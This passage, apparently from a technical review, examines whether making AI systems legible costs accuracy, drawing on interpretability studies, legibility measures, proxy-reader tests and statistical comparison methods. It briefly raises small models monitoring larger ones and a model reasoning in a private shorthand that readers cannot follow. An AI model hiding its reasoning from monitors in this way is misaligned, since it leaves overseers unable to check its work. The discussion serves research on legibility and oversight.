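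Analysts switch to simpler models because of estimation error, so whether they switch depends on how much data they have. The bound that Semenova and colleagues use divides the variance by the number of training cases, so doubling the data offsets a doubling of the variance. The clinic's outcomes are equally noisy in every row of the table above, but the unconstrained system does better once there are 25 patients per group. A comparison on a few thousand noisy records therefore cannot show that the capability cost would still be zero on a few million.

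Noise also shrinks the gap directly, however much data there is. If chance flips a share $\rho$ of the outcomes, a model that would otherwise have had error $e$ has error

$$\rho+(1-2\rho)\,e,$$

so the difference between two models shrinks by the factor $1-2\rho$. With 20% of outcomes flipped, a 10-point gap becomes 6 points.

Whether the legible system's disadvantage has really shrunk depends on the source of the noise. If the outcomes themselves are random, no system can predict the flips, and the legible system is only 6 points less accurate. But if clerks recorded 20% of the diagnoses wrongly, the legible system is still 10 points less accurate on the patients' true diagnoses, and the gap only measures as 6 because of the recording errors. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that 8% to 38.5% of the labels in real data sets are noisy, and suspect that clerical errors are part of the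 reason. At 38.5%, a true gap of 10 points would measure as 2.3.

### A provable cost

In clustering, a legibility constraint can worsen the results in a way that more data cannot fix. Clustering divides points into $k$ groups without labels to learn from. In $k$-medians clustering, each group has a centre, and the aim is to minimise the total distance from the points to their centres, measured by summing the absolute differences on each feature.

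A threshold tree makes the grouping legible. It splits the data with a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one feature with a cutoff, and has exactly one leaf for each group. The "price of explainability", which Moshkovitz and colleagues studied in 2020, is the ratio of the best such tree's total distance to that of the best grouping of any kind, on the data set where the tree does worst by comparison.

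Suppose 20 people answer ten yes-or-no questions. Ten of them each say yes to one question, a different one for each person, and no to the rest. The other ten do the opposite, each saying no to a different question and yes to the rest. The best two groups have centres at "all no" and "all yes". Everyone differs from their centre on one answer, so the total distance is 20.

A tree with two leaves can split people on only one question. Whichever question it uses, one person from each group gives the unusual answer and ends up in the wrong group, where they differ from the centre on nine answers. The total rises to 18 × 1 + 2 × 9 = 36, which is 1.8 times the best. With 100 questions and 200 people, the ratio is 1.98.

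For two groups, the ratio cannot exceed 2. We can prove this by choosing a cut at random, with equal probability along every stretch where the two centres differ. These stretches have total length $D$, the distance between the centres. A point at distance $r$ from its centre falls on the wrong side with probability at most $r/D$, and it is then at most $D$ farther from its new centre than from its old one. On average, this adds at most $r$ to the point's distance, so the expected total distance is at most twice the best total. At least one cut does as well as the average. Later work found that for $k$ groups, the worst ratio grows roughly like the natural logarithm of $k$.

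These are worst cases, so they don't predict the loss on any particular data set. If everyone in one group had said no to the first question and everyone in the other had said yes, that question alone would have separated the groups with no loss. The loss also depends on how strict the constraint is. In the survey example, a tree that asks up to three questions and follows the majority of the answers recovers the best grouping, because nobody gives more than one unusual answer. It needs six leaves instead of two.

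### Rudin's position

The best-known critic of the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who also worked on the Rashomon papers. She has called the trade-off a myth, but in 2018 she rejected only the belief that a trade-off is necessary, and she was writing mainly about structured data with meaningful features. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) found no scientific evidence of a general trade-off, but they also wrote that accuracy almost always falls as models become sparser, particularly when the models are extremely small. Rudin's claim is therefore compatible with a large loss of accuracy at a strict legibility threshold.

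Rudin criticises a diagram that DARPA, the US military's research agency, published in 2016 to announce a programme on explainable AI. The diagram places families of learning methods along a curve on which more accurate methods are less explainable. She objects that it isn't based on any data and that neither axis has a scale. She also points out that anyone can manufacture a trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until its accuracy drops, which is not how an analyst would build a simple model for a real problem.

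Rudin objects to comparing CART, a 1984 algorithm for building decision trees, with a 2018 deep network because CART doesn't search for the best tree as a whole. It chooses splits one at a time and then prunes the result. She says that such methods may use 200 conditions where 5 would be equally accurate.

Breiman, who helped create CART, gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that his grades applied to CART, not to decision trees in general, and that a better tree may have existed that CART could not find. She says newer algorithms can find accurate, sparse trees in seconds or minutes, even on large data sets.

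Better optimisation doesn't always help much, though. In 2018, Rudin herself noted that a company's decision trees, built with modern optimisation software, reportedly often did no better than CART and sometimes did worse. The software may be at fault, or CART may already be close to the best a small tree can do on some problems. To find out which, researchers would need to know the accuracy of the best possible tree of a given size.

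Some of the disagreement is about what counts as simple. Rudin thinks Breiman had in mind linear models and CART trees, whereas she includes any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. One example is the generalised additive model, which computes a score as

$$g(x)=f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_p(x_p).$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve that a person can inspect on a graph. In a linear model, every curve must be a straight line, so the predicted risk of reoffending changes by the same amount with every year of age. An additive model can let the risk fall and then level off. Under her definition, the set of legible systems is larger, so its best member is at least as good.

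### Comparisons on tabular data

In tabular data, each column is a meaningful feature such as age, income or number of past strokes. According to Rudin and colleagues, most learning methods predict about equally well on such data, and logistic regression, a simple linear method, is often hard to beat after minor preparation of the columns. The comparisons Rudin cites vary in how well they support this.

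A much-discussed example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending and that can require more than 130 inputs. On data from Broward County, Florida, a machine-learned list of three rules produced correct and false alarms at rates similar to those of COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

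This shows that the courts could replace COMPAS with something much simpler. It doesn't show that legibility has no capability cost, because COMPAS is a poor substitute for the best unconstrained system. Rudin says that experts designed it without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. She also reports that standard and interpretable learning methods predict reoffending about equally well under many definitions of the outcome, which is more relevant here.

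In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO asked competition entrants to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. One team, which included Rudin, submitted an additive model instead and won a recognition prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the explained black boxes. This is better evidence than the COMPAS comparison, because the entrants were trying to build accurate black boxes for the same data.

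The other, much older case comes from a comment on Breiman's 2001 paper by Bruce Hoadley, who designed scoring models at the same company when it was called Fair Isaac. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connections, and every model that used between 27 and 36 characteristics performed equally well on the test sample. Breiman thought the scorecard was an exception, while Rudin considers it the norm. However, the neural network is more than two decades old, so using it to represent unconstrained models has the same weakness as using CART to represent legible ones.

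Rudin's project on New York City's power grid produced a similar result. On a fixed data set, the algorithms her team tried for predicting failures differed by at most 1%. She argues that understanding the model then helped the team correct the data and improve the model's accuracy, a benefit that a fixed data set can't measure.

Other researchers have reported losses. Caruana and colleagues (2015), in work on healthcare quoted by Dziugaite and colleagues, wrote that a trade-off "must be made" because practitioners turn down opaque models that outperform intelligible ones. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, still describe the question as a debate between those who expect a trade-off and those who think it uncommon. Rudin's evidence on tabular data mostly points to small losses. But most of her examples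 come from her own field, and they concern noisy outcomes such as crime, default and equipment failure, where the Rashomon argument predicts small gaps.

### Images and language

Columns in a table, such as age or income, already carry much of the meaning a model needs, whereas a single pixel or word carries so little that the model has to construct useful features. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage on such raw data, but maintain that interpretable neural networks can perform as well as uninterpretable ones.

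Their evidence comes from a different kind of constraint. In one design, researchers add a layer to the end of an image-recognition network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. The network might identify a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were derived from. A person can see which parts the network matched and how much each match counted, but the earlier layers, which determine which parts count as similar, remain as hard to follow as before. The result is evidence that making the final steps legible reduces accuracy very little, but it doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost in a network that a person could follow from start to finish.

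In 2025, Rudin explicitly limited her claim to noisy outcomes. She treats image recognition and language processing as non-noisy, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. She says enormously complex neural networks dominate on these problems. Near-perfect prediction may be possible on such problems, so a smaller set of models can lose its statistical advantage.

Noise is only part of the explanation. Predicting the next word is noisy too, because many different words can follow the same opening, yet making Gao and colleagues' networks sparser worsened their predictions of Python code. Developers have so much text and code to train on that a very flexible model can learn far more than a simple one before estimation error becomes a problem.

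Grade-school maths problems have definite answers, so the argument from noise gives no reason to expect a legible prover to match an unconstrained one. A looser version of the Rashomon argument may still apply to the solutions, because most problems have many correct ones and at least one is probably easy to follow. A legible solution therefore plausibly exists for nearly every problem the unconstrained model can solve, but a model that must reason legibly also has to find it. Kim and Lee's translator avoided this difficulty because it received the answer before it wrote the proof.

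## What counts as human-understandable?

Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Kirchner and colleagues tested whether a contractor could judge a solution correctly in 45 seconds. A page of dense algebra could pass Rudin's test and fail theirs. The measured capability cost depends on the test chosen, because the test determines which systems count as legible and therefore how capable the best legible system is.

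Researchers mostly use three kinds of test for whether something is human-understandable. A structural count measures size, such as the number of rules in a list, leaves on a tree or connections in a circuit. A proxy-reader test measures whether a weaker model can check or use a system's output in place of a person. A human test gives people a task, such as predicting what the system will do, spotting its mistakes or judging its answers under a time limit.

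*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) orders tests by how close they come to real use. In an application-grounded evaluation, the system's intended users do their actual work with it, such as doctors diagnosing patients. A human-grounded evaluation gives a simpler task to people who may have no special training. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal stand-in for understanding. Structural counts and proxy readers belong to this last level.

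Tests without people are easier to run, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the measure used in place of human understanding. A study that uses the size of decision trees as its measure, for example, needs earlier evidence that people understand smaller trees better. Without it, the study measures only the capability lost by limiting the number of leaves, which may differ from the capability lost by making the model understandable.

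### Structural counts

A structural count is exact, anyone can reproduce it, and an algorithm can minimise it directly. But it ignores what the counted pieces contain. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks", and suggest that understanding depends on their form and organisation as well as their number. A list of three rules with 15 conditions each has fewer rules than a list of five rules with two conditions each, but a reader has to check up to 45 conditions instead of 10.

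If a rule allows a model to use only one feature, a developer could exploit it by training a large neural network to calculate a "risk index" and then presenting a model that predicts trouble whenever the index exceeds 50. The final model has only one feature and one cutoff, but nobody can understand how it works because the index comes from the neural network.

The number of chunks also depends on the reader. A clinician may take in "neurological disorder" as one idea, while someone else needs the list of diseases. And counts of different things are hard to compare. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how anyone would rank a model with few features against one with few prototypes, which are typical examples that the model compares with each new case.

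### Crisp units that carried no information

Structural tests become less reliable when developers train a system to pass them. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. The experiments use transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with 125 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Oskin built the network from detectors with values between 0 (some feature of the text is absent) and 1 (it is present), whereas the value of a single unit in an ordinary transformer has no fixed meaning. Pairs of detectors form combinations such as "A and B" or "A and not B".

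A detector with a value of 0.5 is hard to read, so Oskin added a training penalty of $v(1-v)$ for each value $v$, which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. The detectors became crisp, but most of those in the feed-forward layers (one of the two main kinds of layer in a transformer) got stuck at a single value whatever the text. Only 2% were still both crisp and responsive. The model also became worse at predicting the last word of a passage. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty where lower is better, was 240, compared with 153 when Oskin left the feed-forward detectors out of the penalty.

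To see why, take the average of the penalty over many pieces of text. If $\mu$ is the detector's mean value, then

$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)]=\mu(1-\mu)-\mathrm{Var}(v).$$

A useful detector might be 1 in half of the texts and 0 in the other half. Its mean is 0.5 and its variance is 0.25, so its average penalty is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. A dead detector that is always 1 has a mean of 1 and no variance, so its average penalty is also 0. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the useful detector, and a detector can avoid it more easily by becoming constant. Once constant, it receives almost no training signal that could make it vary again. A test that counted only crisp values would have rated the damaged model as highly legible.

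Oskin's repair was a second penalty on any detector whose variance is below 0.003:

$$\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{0.003}\right).$$

This doesn't penalize detectors for being rarely active. A detector that outputs 1 for 1% of words and 0 for the rest has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, well above the limit. With the second penalty in place from the start of training, the share of crisp and responsive feed-forward detectors rose from 2% to 25%, and perplexity fell to 144. The share reached 78% when Oskin also let each unit learn how much to behave like an ordinary unit.

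A person may not be able to understand a detector even if it is crisp and responsive. Oskin looked at which words each detector's unit promotes and found that only 38.7% of the feed-forward detectors corresponded to a recognisable category of words. Correcting for differences in how each layer represents information raised this to 65.3%. The remaining detectors, about a third, respond to something definite that the method could not identify.

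The repaired measure has its own weakness because the training penalty and the test use the same variance limit, 0.003. Training does little to push a detector's variance far above that limit, so many detectors end up just over it. A slight drift can move them below it, and Oskin warns that the count can change by tens of points between checkpoints while crispness hardly changes.

In another experiment, Oskin penalised detectors for being active at the same time. This lowered the share of crisp and responsive detectors from about 79% to 62%, but could also shorten explanations of single predictions. When the model continued "The cat is much bigger" with "than", about 15 components accounted for the choice, compared with about 31 without the extra penalty. A conventional transformer of the same size needed about 1,200. Whether the extra penalty made the model more legible depends on which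 structural measure we use, the share of readable parts or the length of an explanation. Oskin reports that language performance stayed level with the conventional model's, but each result comes from a single training run.

### Proxy readers

A test that requires someone to use the content can catch failures that a count misses, such as dead detectors, which would be little use to a reader. A weaker model can take this test cheaply for thousands of outputs.

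Roytburg and colleagues used weaker models in this way when they asked them to finish incomplete reasoning. They cut off each piece of reasoning, or trace, at many points from near the start to the end. A trace's "transfer utility" is the weaker model's accuracy averaged over all the cut-off points, so a trace scores well if it helps early. The two readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion. The tasks were 5,000 competition maths problems, 448 graduate-level science questions and 1,585 logic puzzles from law-school admission tests. Seven of the 12 models show the pattern:

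| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

The headline finding about the highest-performing models holds for GPT-OSS-120B, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are also among the most accurate and produced some of the most useful traces. The correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was only −0.39. Trace length predicted transfer utility better, with a correlation of +0.68. Concise traces often leave out steps that only a strong model can fill in.

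Long traces might score well just because they contain more text or mention the answer early, so the researchers checked both possibilities. Rankings adjusted for length had a correlation of 0.73 with the originals, and rankings based only on the text before the correct answer appeared had an average correlation of 0.84. Most of the pattern therefore seems to come from other features of the traces.

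Transfer utility doesn't measure whether a reader can catch mistakes. The score uses only traces that led to a correct answer, so a reader that accepts every step does well. In a separate test, the team inserted errors into some traces and asked weak models to judge whether each complete trace was right or wrong. On maths, the models with more useful traces were also easier to check. The correlation between transfer utility and the share of flagged traces that were actually wrong was 0.90. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared after adjusting for length, and it was negative for the models' own mistakes. The researchers suggest that small readers can recheck a line of arithmetic but lack the scientific knowledge to spot a false statement.

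*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses a stricter version of the task, in which the reader doesn't see the problem. In one example, a baker makes 36 muffins in the morning, and the trace is cut off as it starts to divide 36 by 2 for the afternoon. The reader has to predict the final answer, 54. Hiding the problem stops a capable reader from ignoring the trace and solving the problem independently. The paper also measures "self-legibility" by having a model continue its own reasoning. That score should not replace a measure of human understanding, since a model might follow a private shorthand that nobody else can read.

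Roytburg and colleagues found that their two readers, both small models, ranked the 12 models similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, so the result doesn't depend much on which small model does the reading. People might still rank the models differently, and the researchers list the lack of human readers as a limitation. The most obvious difference is that people lose patience with long traces. OpenReasoning-32B's traces averaged 5,716 tokens, which would take a person about 17 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, assuming three-quarters of a word per token. Gemma-3-12B's averaged 686 tokens, or about two minutes. Someone with only five minutes might well learn more from the shorter trace.

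### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Human tests avoid the problem of validating a stand-in, but they can give conflicting results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, showed this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model was a formula that added up contributions from either two or eight features of the apartment. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which the two formulas gave the same rounded prediction, with one exception, so almost any difference in behaviour had to come from how they presented the model.

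As expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output, so that version was the most legible by that test. But they didn't follow the model's predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though participants would have been more accurate on typical apartments if they had copied the model.

The researchers used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms to test whether people could catch a mistake. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than one of the same size with a single bathroom. People who saw the formula corrected the inflated prediction less than people who saw only the prediction. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

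The third experiment, in which participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, found no such difference. The researchers suspected that a screen full of numbers had distracted people from the odd layout, and that making an estimate first led them to look at the apartment before the numbers. They tested this in the fourth experiment by warning some participants that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the mistake if they got no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

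A structural count cannot detect any of this, because a formula gets the same score whether or not people see it. A test of prediction alone cannot detect it either. In the fourth experiment, the model had only two features, yet seeing its formula made people worse at catching its mistakes. A study that called the model legible because people could predict its outputs would have missed this problem, which is serious for anyone relying on those people to catch errors.

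### Are interpretable models easier to understand?

Researchers often treat certain types of model as interpretable without measuring whether they are. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption with two studies of 168 people each. In one, people who worked in education saw models that predict which Portuguese secondary-school students will fail. In the other, people who worked in real estate saw models that predict whether a house near Seattle will sell for at least $645,000.

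Each participant saw one supposedly interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees. Some participants also saw SHAP explanations for the forest, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Participants had to predict the model's output for one student or house and name the feature that most affected the model's predictions overall.

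On both tasks, the researchers found no significant difference between the interpretable models and the black boxes, and participants rated the interpretable ones as more confusing. Participants were worst at naming the most important feature when they had a decision tree. They often picked the feature at the top of the tree, which wasn't always the right answer.

The result is good reason not to assume that a tree or a regression is easy to understand, but it is weaker evidence that black boxes are equally understandable. Each participant did each task only once per model, and a guess would get the first task right half the time, so the studies could easily have missed a real difference. Everyone also saw how important each feature was to the model overall, so they could answer the second task's question without following the model. The researchers acknowledge that some participants misread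 that question as being about the individual student or house.

Asking people to predict a model's outputs tests whether they know what it does, not how it works. A teacher may correctly guess that a model will flag a student with many absences just because absences are a bad sign. Being able to predict outputs may be enough for deciding when to rely on the model, but it doesn't satisfy a constraint that requires people to understand the model's internal workings.

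The studies also illustrate why an estimate of the capability cost has to take accuracy and legibility from the same system. On the housing data, the best black box, XGBoost, beat the best interpretable model by 7 percentage points when the researchers scored only the top quarter of predictions. But the participants never saw XGBoost. They saw a random forest, which tied with the decision tree at 78%.

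### Two systems under four tests

Bell and colleagues' accuracy figures for the student data illustrate the effect of the definition. Suppose a school can tutor a quarter of its students. The relevant measure is precision, the share of students flagged for tutoring who would have failed. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, had a precision of 77%, the same as the best black box. The decision tree had a precision of 58%.

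In this hypothetical comparison, the regression has one weight for each of the 33 features, while the tree has 30 cutoffs and uses about five of them for any one student. These are the only two candidates for the legible system. The test results in the table are invented, though the last one follows the pattern Bell and colleagues found with linear regression and trees.

| Test of legibility | Systems that pass | Best legible precision | Capability cost |
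|---|---|---|---|
| At most 40 numbers | Both | 77% | 0 points |
| Teachers predict the output in one minute without a calculator | Tree | 58% | 19 points |
| Teachers predict the output in ten minutes with a calculator | Both | 77% | 0 points |
| Teachers name the most important feature | Regression | 77% | 0 points |

Under the structural count, both systems are legible, so the school can use the more precise one and loses nothing. In the one-minute test, a teacher can follow five branches of the tree but can't multiply and add 33 numbers. If teachers predict the tree's output correctly 95% of the time and the regression's 70% of the time, and the pass mark is 90%, then only the tree is legible and the school loses 19 points by using it.

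The systems and their precision are the same in every row. A third candidate could change the one-minute result, because a regression with only six features might pass that test and have a precision well above 58%. The 19 points are therefore an upper limit on the loss of precision under that test.

### The reader and the time available

The second and third rows of the table show that changing only the reading conditions can remove the whole capability cost. Doshi-Velez and Kim list both time and expertise among the factors that a study should report. Someone deciding at a patient's bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may spend hours on one. Experts may also prefer a larger model that includes facts they already know to a smaller one that omits those facts.

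Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments illustrate both factors. The researchers had read the model's formula, so they knew it would overvalue an apartment with three bathrooms, a flaw they say would have been harder to find in a black box. Seeing the same formula made participants less likely to correct the mistake. These participants had no specialist training and, in the first experiment, worked through 22 apartments for $2.50.

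A longer time limit works like a lower threshold, so it can only reduce the measured capability cost, as long as readers are free to stop early. A study can therefore make this cost look small by giving experts an afternoon, or large by giving non-experts 30 seconds. Neither choice is inherently wrong, but the study's readers should resemble the people who will rely on the system.

The intended reader may be a model rather than a person. Roytburg and colleagues have in mind small models that monitor larger ones, so testing with a small model means testing with the actual user. This is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's highest level of evaluation, except that it involves no people. But passing such a test only shows that a system is legible to a machine. If people are supposed to review the cases that the monitor flags, the system also needs to be tested with people.

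### Choosing the definition after seeing the results

With results like those in the table, a researcher who believes that legibility doesn't reduce capability could report the structural count, and one who believes that it reduces capability substantially could report the one-minute test. Both results would be accurate under the chosen definition. Researchers could also choose a pass mark that supports their view. Lowering it from 90% to 70% would let the regression pass the one-minute test and reduce the capability cost from 19 points to zero.

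This can happen without intent to mislead, for example when a team tries several tests and keeps the one with the clearest result. Suppose two systems are equally legible and a team compares them with ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of showing a false difference. The chance that at least one test shows a difference is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues guarded against this by pre-registering their hypotheses, or recording them before collecting the data. Another apartment in their first experiment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, shows why this is useful. The pre-registered measure, how far people's estimates departed from the model's prediction, did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers later compared the estimates with the actual selling price, and by that measure the people who saw the formula did worse. Either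 result alone would have given readers a misleadingly simple picture, but the researchers reported both and labelled the later one as an unplanned analysis.

Training can exploit a definition even when the researcher fixed it in advance, as Oskin found, so pre-registration isn't enough. A study also needs a test that plays no part in training, such as Kirchner and colleagues' test with human readers.

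## How is a cost, or its absence, read off the results?

Even when researchers fix the legibility test in advance, they can calculate several costs from the same results. In an invented example, a team trains three models for accuracy alone and three with a method meant to make solutions more legible. The team measures legibility as the share of solutions that readers judge correctly within a time limit.

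| Run | Training | Legibility | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | Accuracy alone | 0.55 | 80% |
| U2 | Accuracy alone | 0.70 | 76% |
| U3 | Accuracy alone | 0.85 | 66% |
| L1 | Legibility method | 0.70 | 74% |
| L2 | Legibility method | 0.85 | 73% |
| L3 | Legibility method | 0.92 | 66% |

The team could report a loss of 2, 6 or 7 points, or a gain of 7.

| Comparison | Result | Question it answers |
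|---|---|---|
| U1 and L1, the most accurate run of each kind | Loss of 6 | How much accuracy does the method lose if nobody minds how legible the solutions are? |
| U2 and L1, both at 0.70 | Loss of 2 | Which kind of training is better at a legibility of 0.70? |
| U3 and L2, both at 0.85 | Gain of 7 | Which kind of training is better at a legibility of 0.85? |
| U1 and L2 | Loss of 7 | How much accuracy does it cost to require a legibility of at least 0.85? |

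Only the last row gives the capability cost as defined earlier, which is the score of the best system overall minus the score of the best system that meets the threshold. This cost is compatible with the gain of 7 in the row above. Without the legibility method, a team that had to meet the 0.85 threshold would use U3 and lose 14 points, but with the method it can use L2 and lose 7. The method therefore halves the capability cost, though a paper that reported only the gain could lead readers to think there was no cost.

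### Building a frontier from separate runs

To build a Pareto frontier, researchers vary a setting that trades legibility against capability, such as the share of weights forced to zero or the number of training steps. They measure both properties of each resulting system, then discard the dominated ones. A system is dominated if another beats it on one property without losing to it on the other. In the example, U2 dominates L1 and L2 dominates U3, which leaves U1, U2, L2 and L3. The cost is therefore 0 for legibility thresholds up to 0.55, then 4 points up to 0.70, 7 points up to 0.85 and 14 points up to 0.92. Above 0.92, no system qualifies, so the team can't say what the cost would be.

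These costs rise in steps because the team has built no systems that fall between its runs. Drawing a straight line from U2 to L2 would imply that such systems exist. A developer can sometimes create one by sending each problem to one of the two models at random. An even split would have an average accuracy of 74.5% and an average legibility of 0.775. This does not help if the threshold applies to each type of problem separately, because U2 would still handle half of each type.

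One point per method isn't enough to draw a frontier. Suppose the team had trained only U1 and L2. L2 is 7 points less accurate and much more legible, but the team wouldn't know what accuracy-only training could achieve at a legibility of 0.85. The legibility method would be a poor choice if accuracy-only training could reach 79% there, but a good one if it could reach only 66%. Kirchner and colleagues estimate their legibility tax from a chart with one point per system, so the same uncertainty applies to it. Krishnamachari notes in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) that plotting whole frontiers also addresses the suspicion that researchers picked a flattering setting.

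A frontier can also show how much legibility a method adds at equal capability. Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and an ordinary network that predicted code about equally well and found that the sparse network's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

Comparing models at equal capability can make a legibility constraint appear to have no cost. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) built legible language models, in which only a few of a very large set of internal features are active at once. The better of their two large models scored 31.1% on a test of predicting a passage's last word, and the ordinary transformer scored 29.3%. However, the team trained the ordinary transformer only until its general prediction error was within 1% of the legible model's. This took 3 billion tokens, while the legible model used 20 billion.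 Mack and colleagues estimate that the legible model's training cost was 8 to 14 times that of an ordinary transformer of similar capability.

### Reducing a frontier to one number

Researchers who want to rank methods often replace the whole curve with the area under it. Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, paired a black box with a list of readable rules, so that a user can take either the rule's prediction or the black box's. They define transparency, $t$, as the share of cases that the rules decide. If $A(t)$ is the accuracy at that transparency, the area under the transparency–accuracy curve is

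$$\text{AUTAC}=\int_0^1 A(t)\,dt.$$

In their customer credit illustration, one rule decides 40% of cases and lowers accuracy by 0.2 points. Two rules decide 70% and lower it by 0.3, and the full list decides every case and lowers it by 2.8. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area under the curve that is 0.58 points below the black box's accuracy. This is the average loss over all levels of transparency, but a particular user may face a different one. A lender who must explain every decision loses 2.8 points, while one who needs to explain only 70% loses 0.3.

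Pan and colleagues use the average because they don't know what level of transparency a user will want. This gives every value of $t$ equal weight, which is at least easy to interpret when $t$ is a share of cases. Many legibility scores have no such natural unit, so the choice of scale can change which method has the better average.

In the invented example, we can average the best accuracy available at each threshold between 0.55 and 0.85. The accuracy-only runs average 71.0% and the legibility runs 73.5%. Suppose a different reading test gives U1 a score of 0.10 instead of 0.55 and leaves the other five scores alone. The runs stay in the same order, but the range now starts at 0.10, and U2 is the best accuracy-only run over four times as much of it as U3. The accuracy-only runs now average 74.0% and the legibility runs 73.8%, so the ranking reverses.

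The cost at a chosen threshold doesn't have this problem. If L2 only just meets the requirement, the cost is 7 points whatever number L2 has on the scale.

### Why "no significant difference" is not zero

Pan and colleagues' main table bolds the best method on each data set and any method "not significantly different" from it, but the bolded methods may not perform equally well. On a medical data set of 1,151 cases, their method had an area of 0.688 and one rival had 0.669. Given how much the results varied over five splits of the data, the gap would have to be about 0.03 to be significant in an ordinary unpaired t-test, so a loss of 2 points could easily go undetected.

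Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that a non-significant result means only that the data would not be surprising if the true difference were zero. The same data might be equally unsurprising if the true difference were 4 points. He cites a finding that about 38% of articles with non-significant results in one psychology journal nevertheless accepted that there was no effect. In an extreme case, *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compares two language models on German questions with incomplete context and finds no significant difference, but the 95% confidence interval extended about 25 points in either direction.

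The size of the test largely determines what a study can rule out. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error given by Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and the 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. At 57% accuracy on 1,024 problems, that is about ±3 points. If two models with this accuracy had each answered a different set of 1,024 problems, the interval for the difference between them would be about ±4.3 points. Two identical scores would then be compatible with a loss of 4 points.

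Giving both models the same $n$ problems allows a much more precise comparison, because easy and hard problems affect both scores alike. Let $d$ be the share of problems that exactly one of the models gets right. When the scores are close, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. Kim and Lee's solver and translator gave the same answer on 99.8% of 1,024 problems, so their scores can differ by only about two problems, or 0.2 points. They might disagree more often on new problems from the same source, but two disagreements in 1,024 make a rate above about 0.7% unlikely. The loss can't be larger than the rate of disagreement, so a paired analysis limits it to about 0.7 points, compared with about 4 for an unpaired analysis.

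Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much the comparison method matters on HumanEval, a popular set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models that solve about half the problems, an unpaired comparison can detect only differences of 11 points or more. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many attempts at each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. A team that ran each model once and compared the totals could miss a 10-point drop caused by a legibility constraint.

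Related questions carry less information than independent ones, and Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage. Also, results from one pair of trained models on 1,024 problems apply only to those two models. Retraining both from new random starting points might change the gap by several points, so Krishnamachari recommends treating each independent run as one observation, however many measurements it produces, and suggests at least ten runs.

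### Testing for equivalence

Statistical tests can show that a capability cost is too small to matter, though not that it is exactly zero. Before seeing the results, researchers choose a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then run two one-sided tests, one of whether the difference could be $-\Delta$ or lower and the other of whether it could be $+\Delta$ or higher. If they can reject both possibilities, they conclude that the systems are equivalent within the margin. With the usual 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$.

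The method comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Combining the method with an ordinary significance test gives four possible outcomes. The numbers here are invented, and the margin is 2 points.

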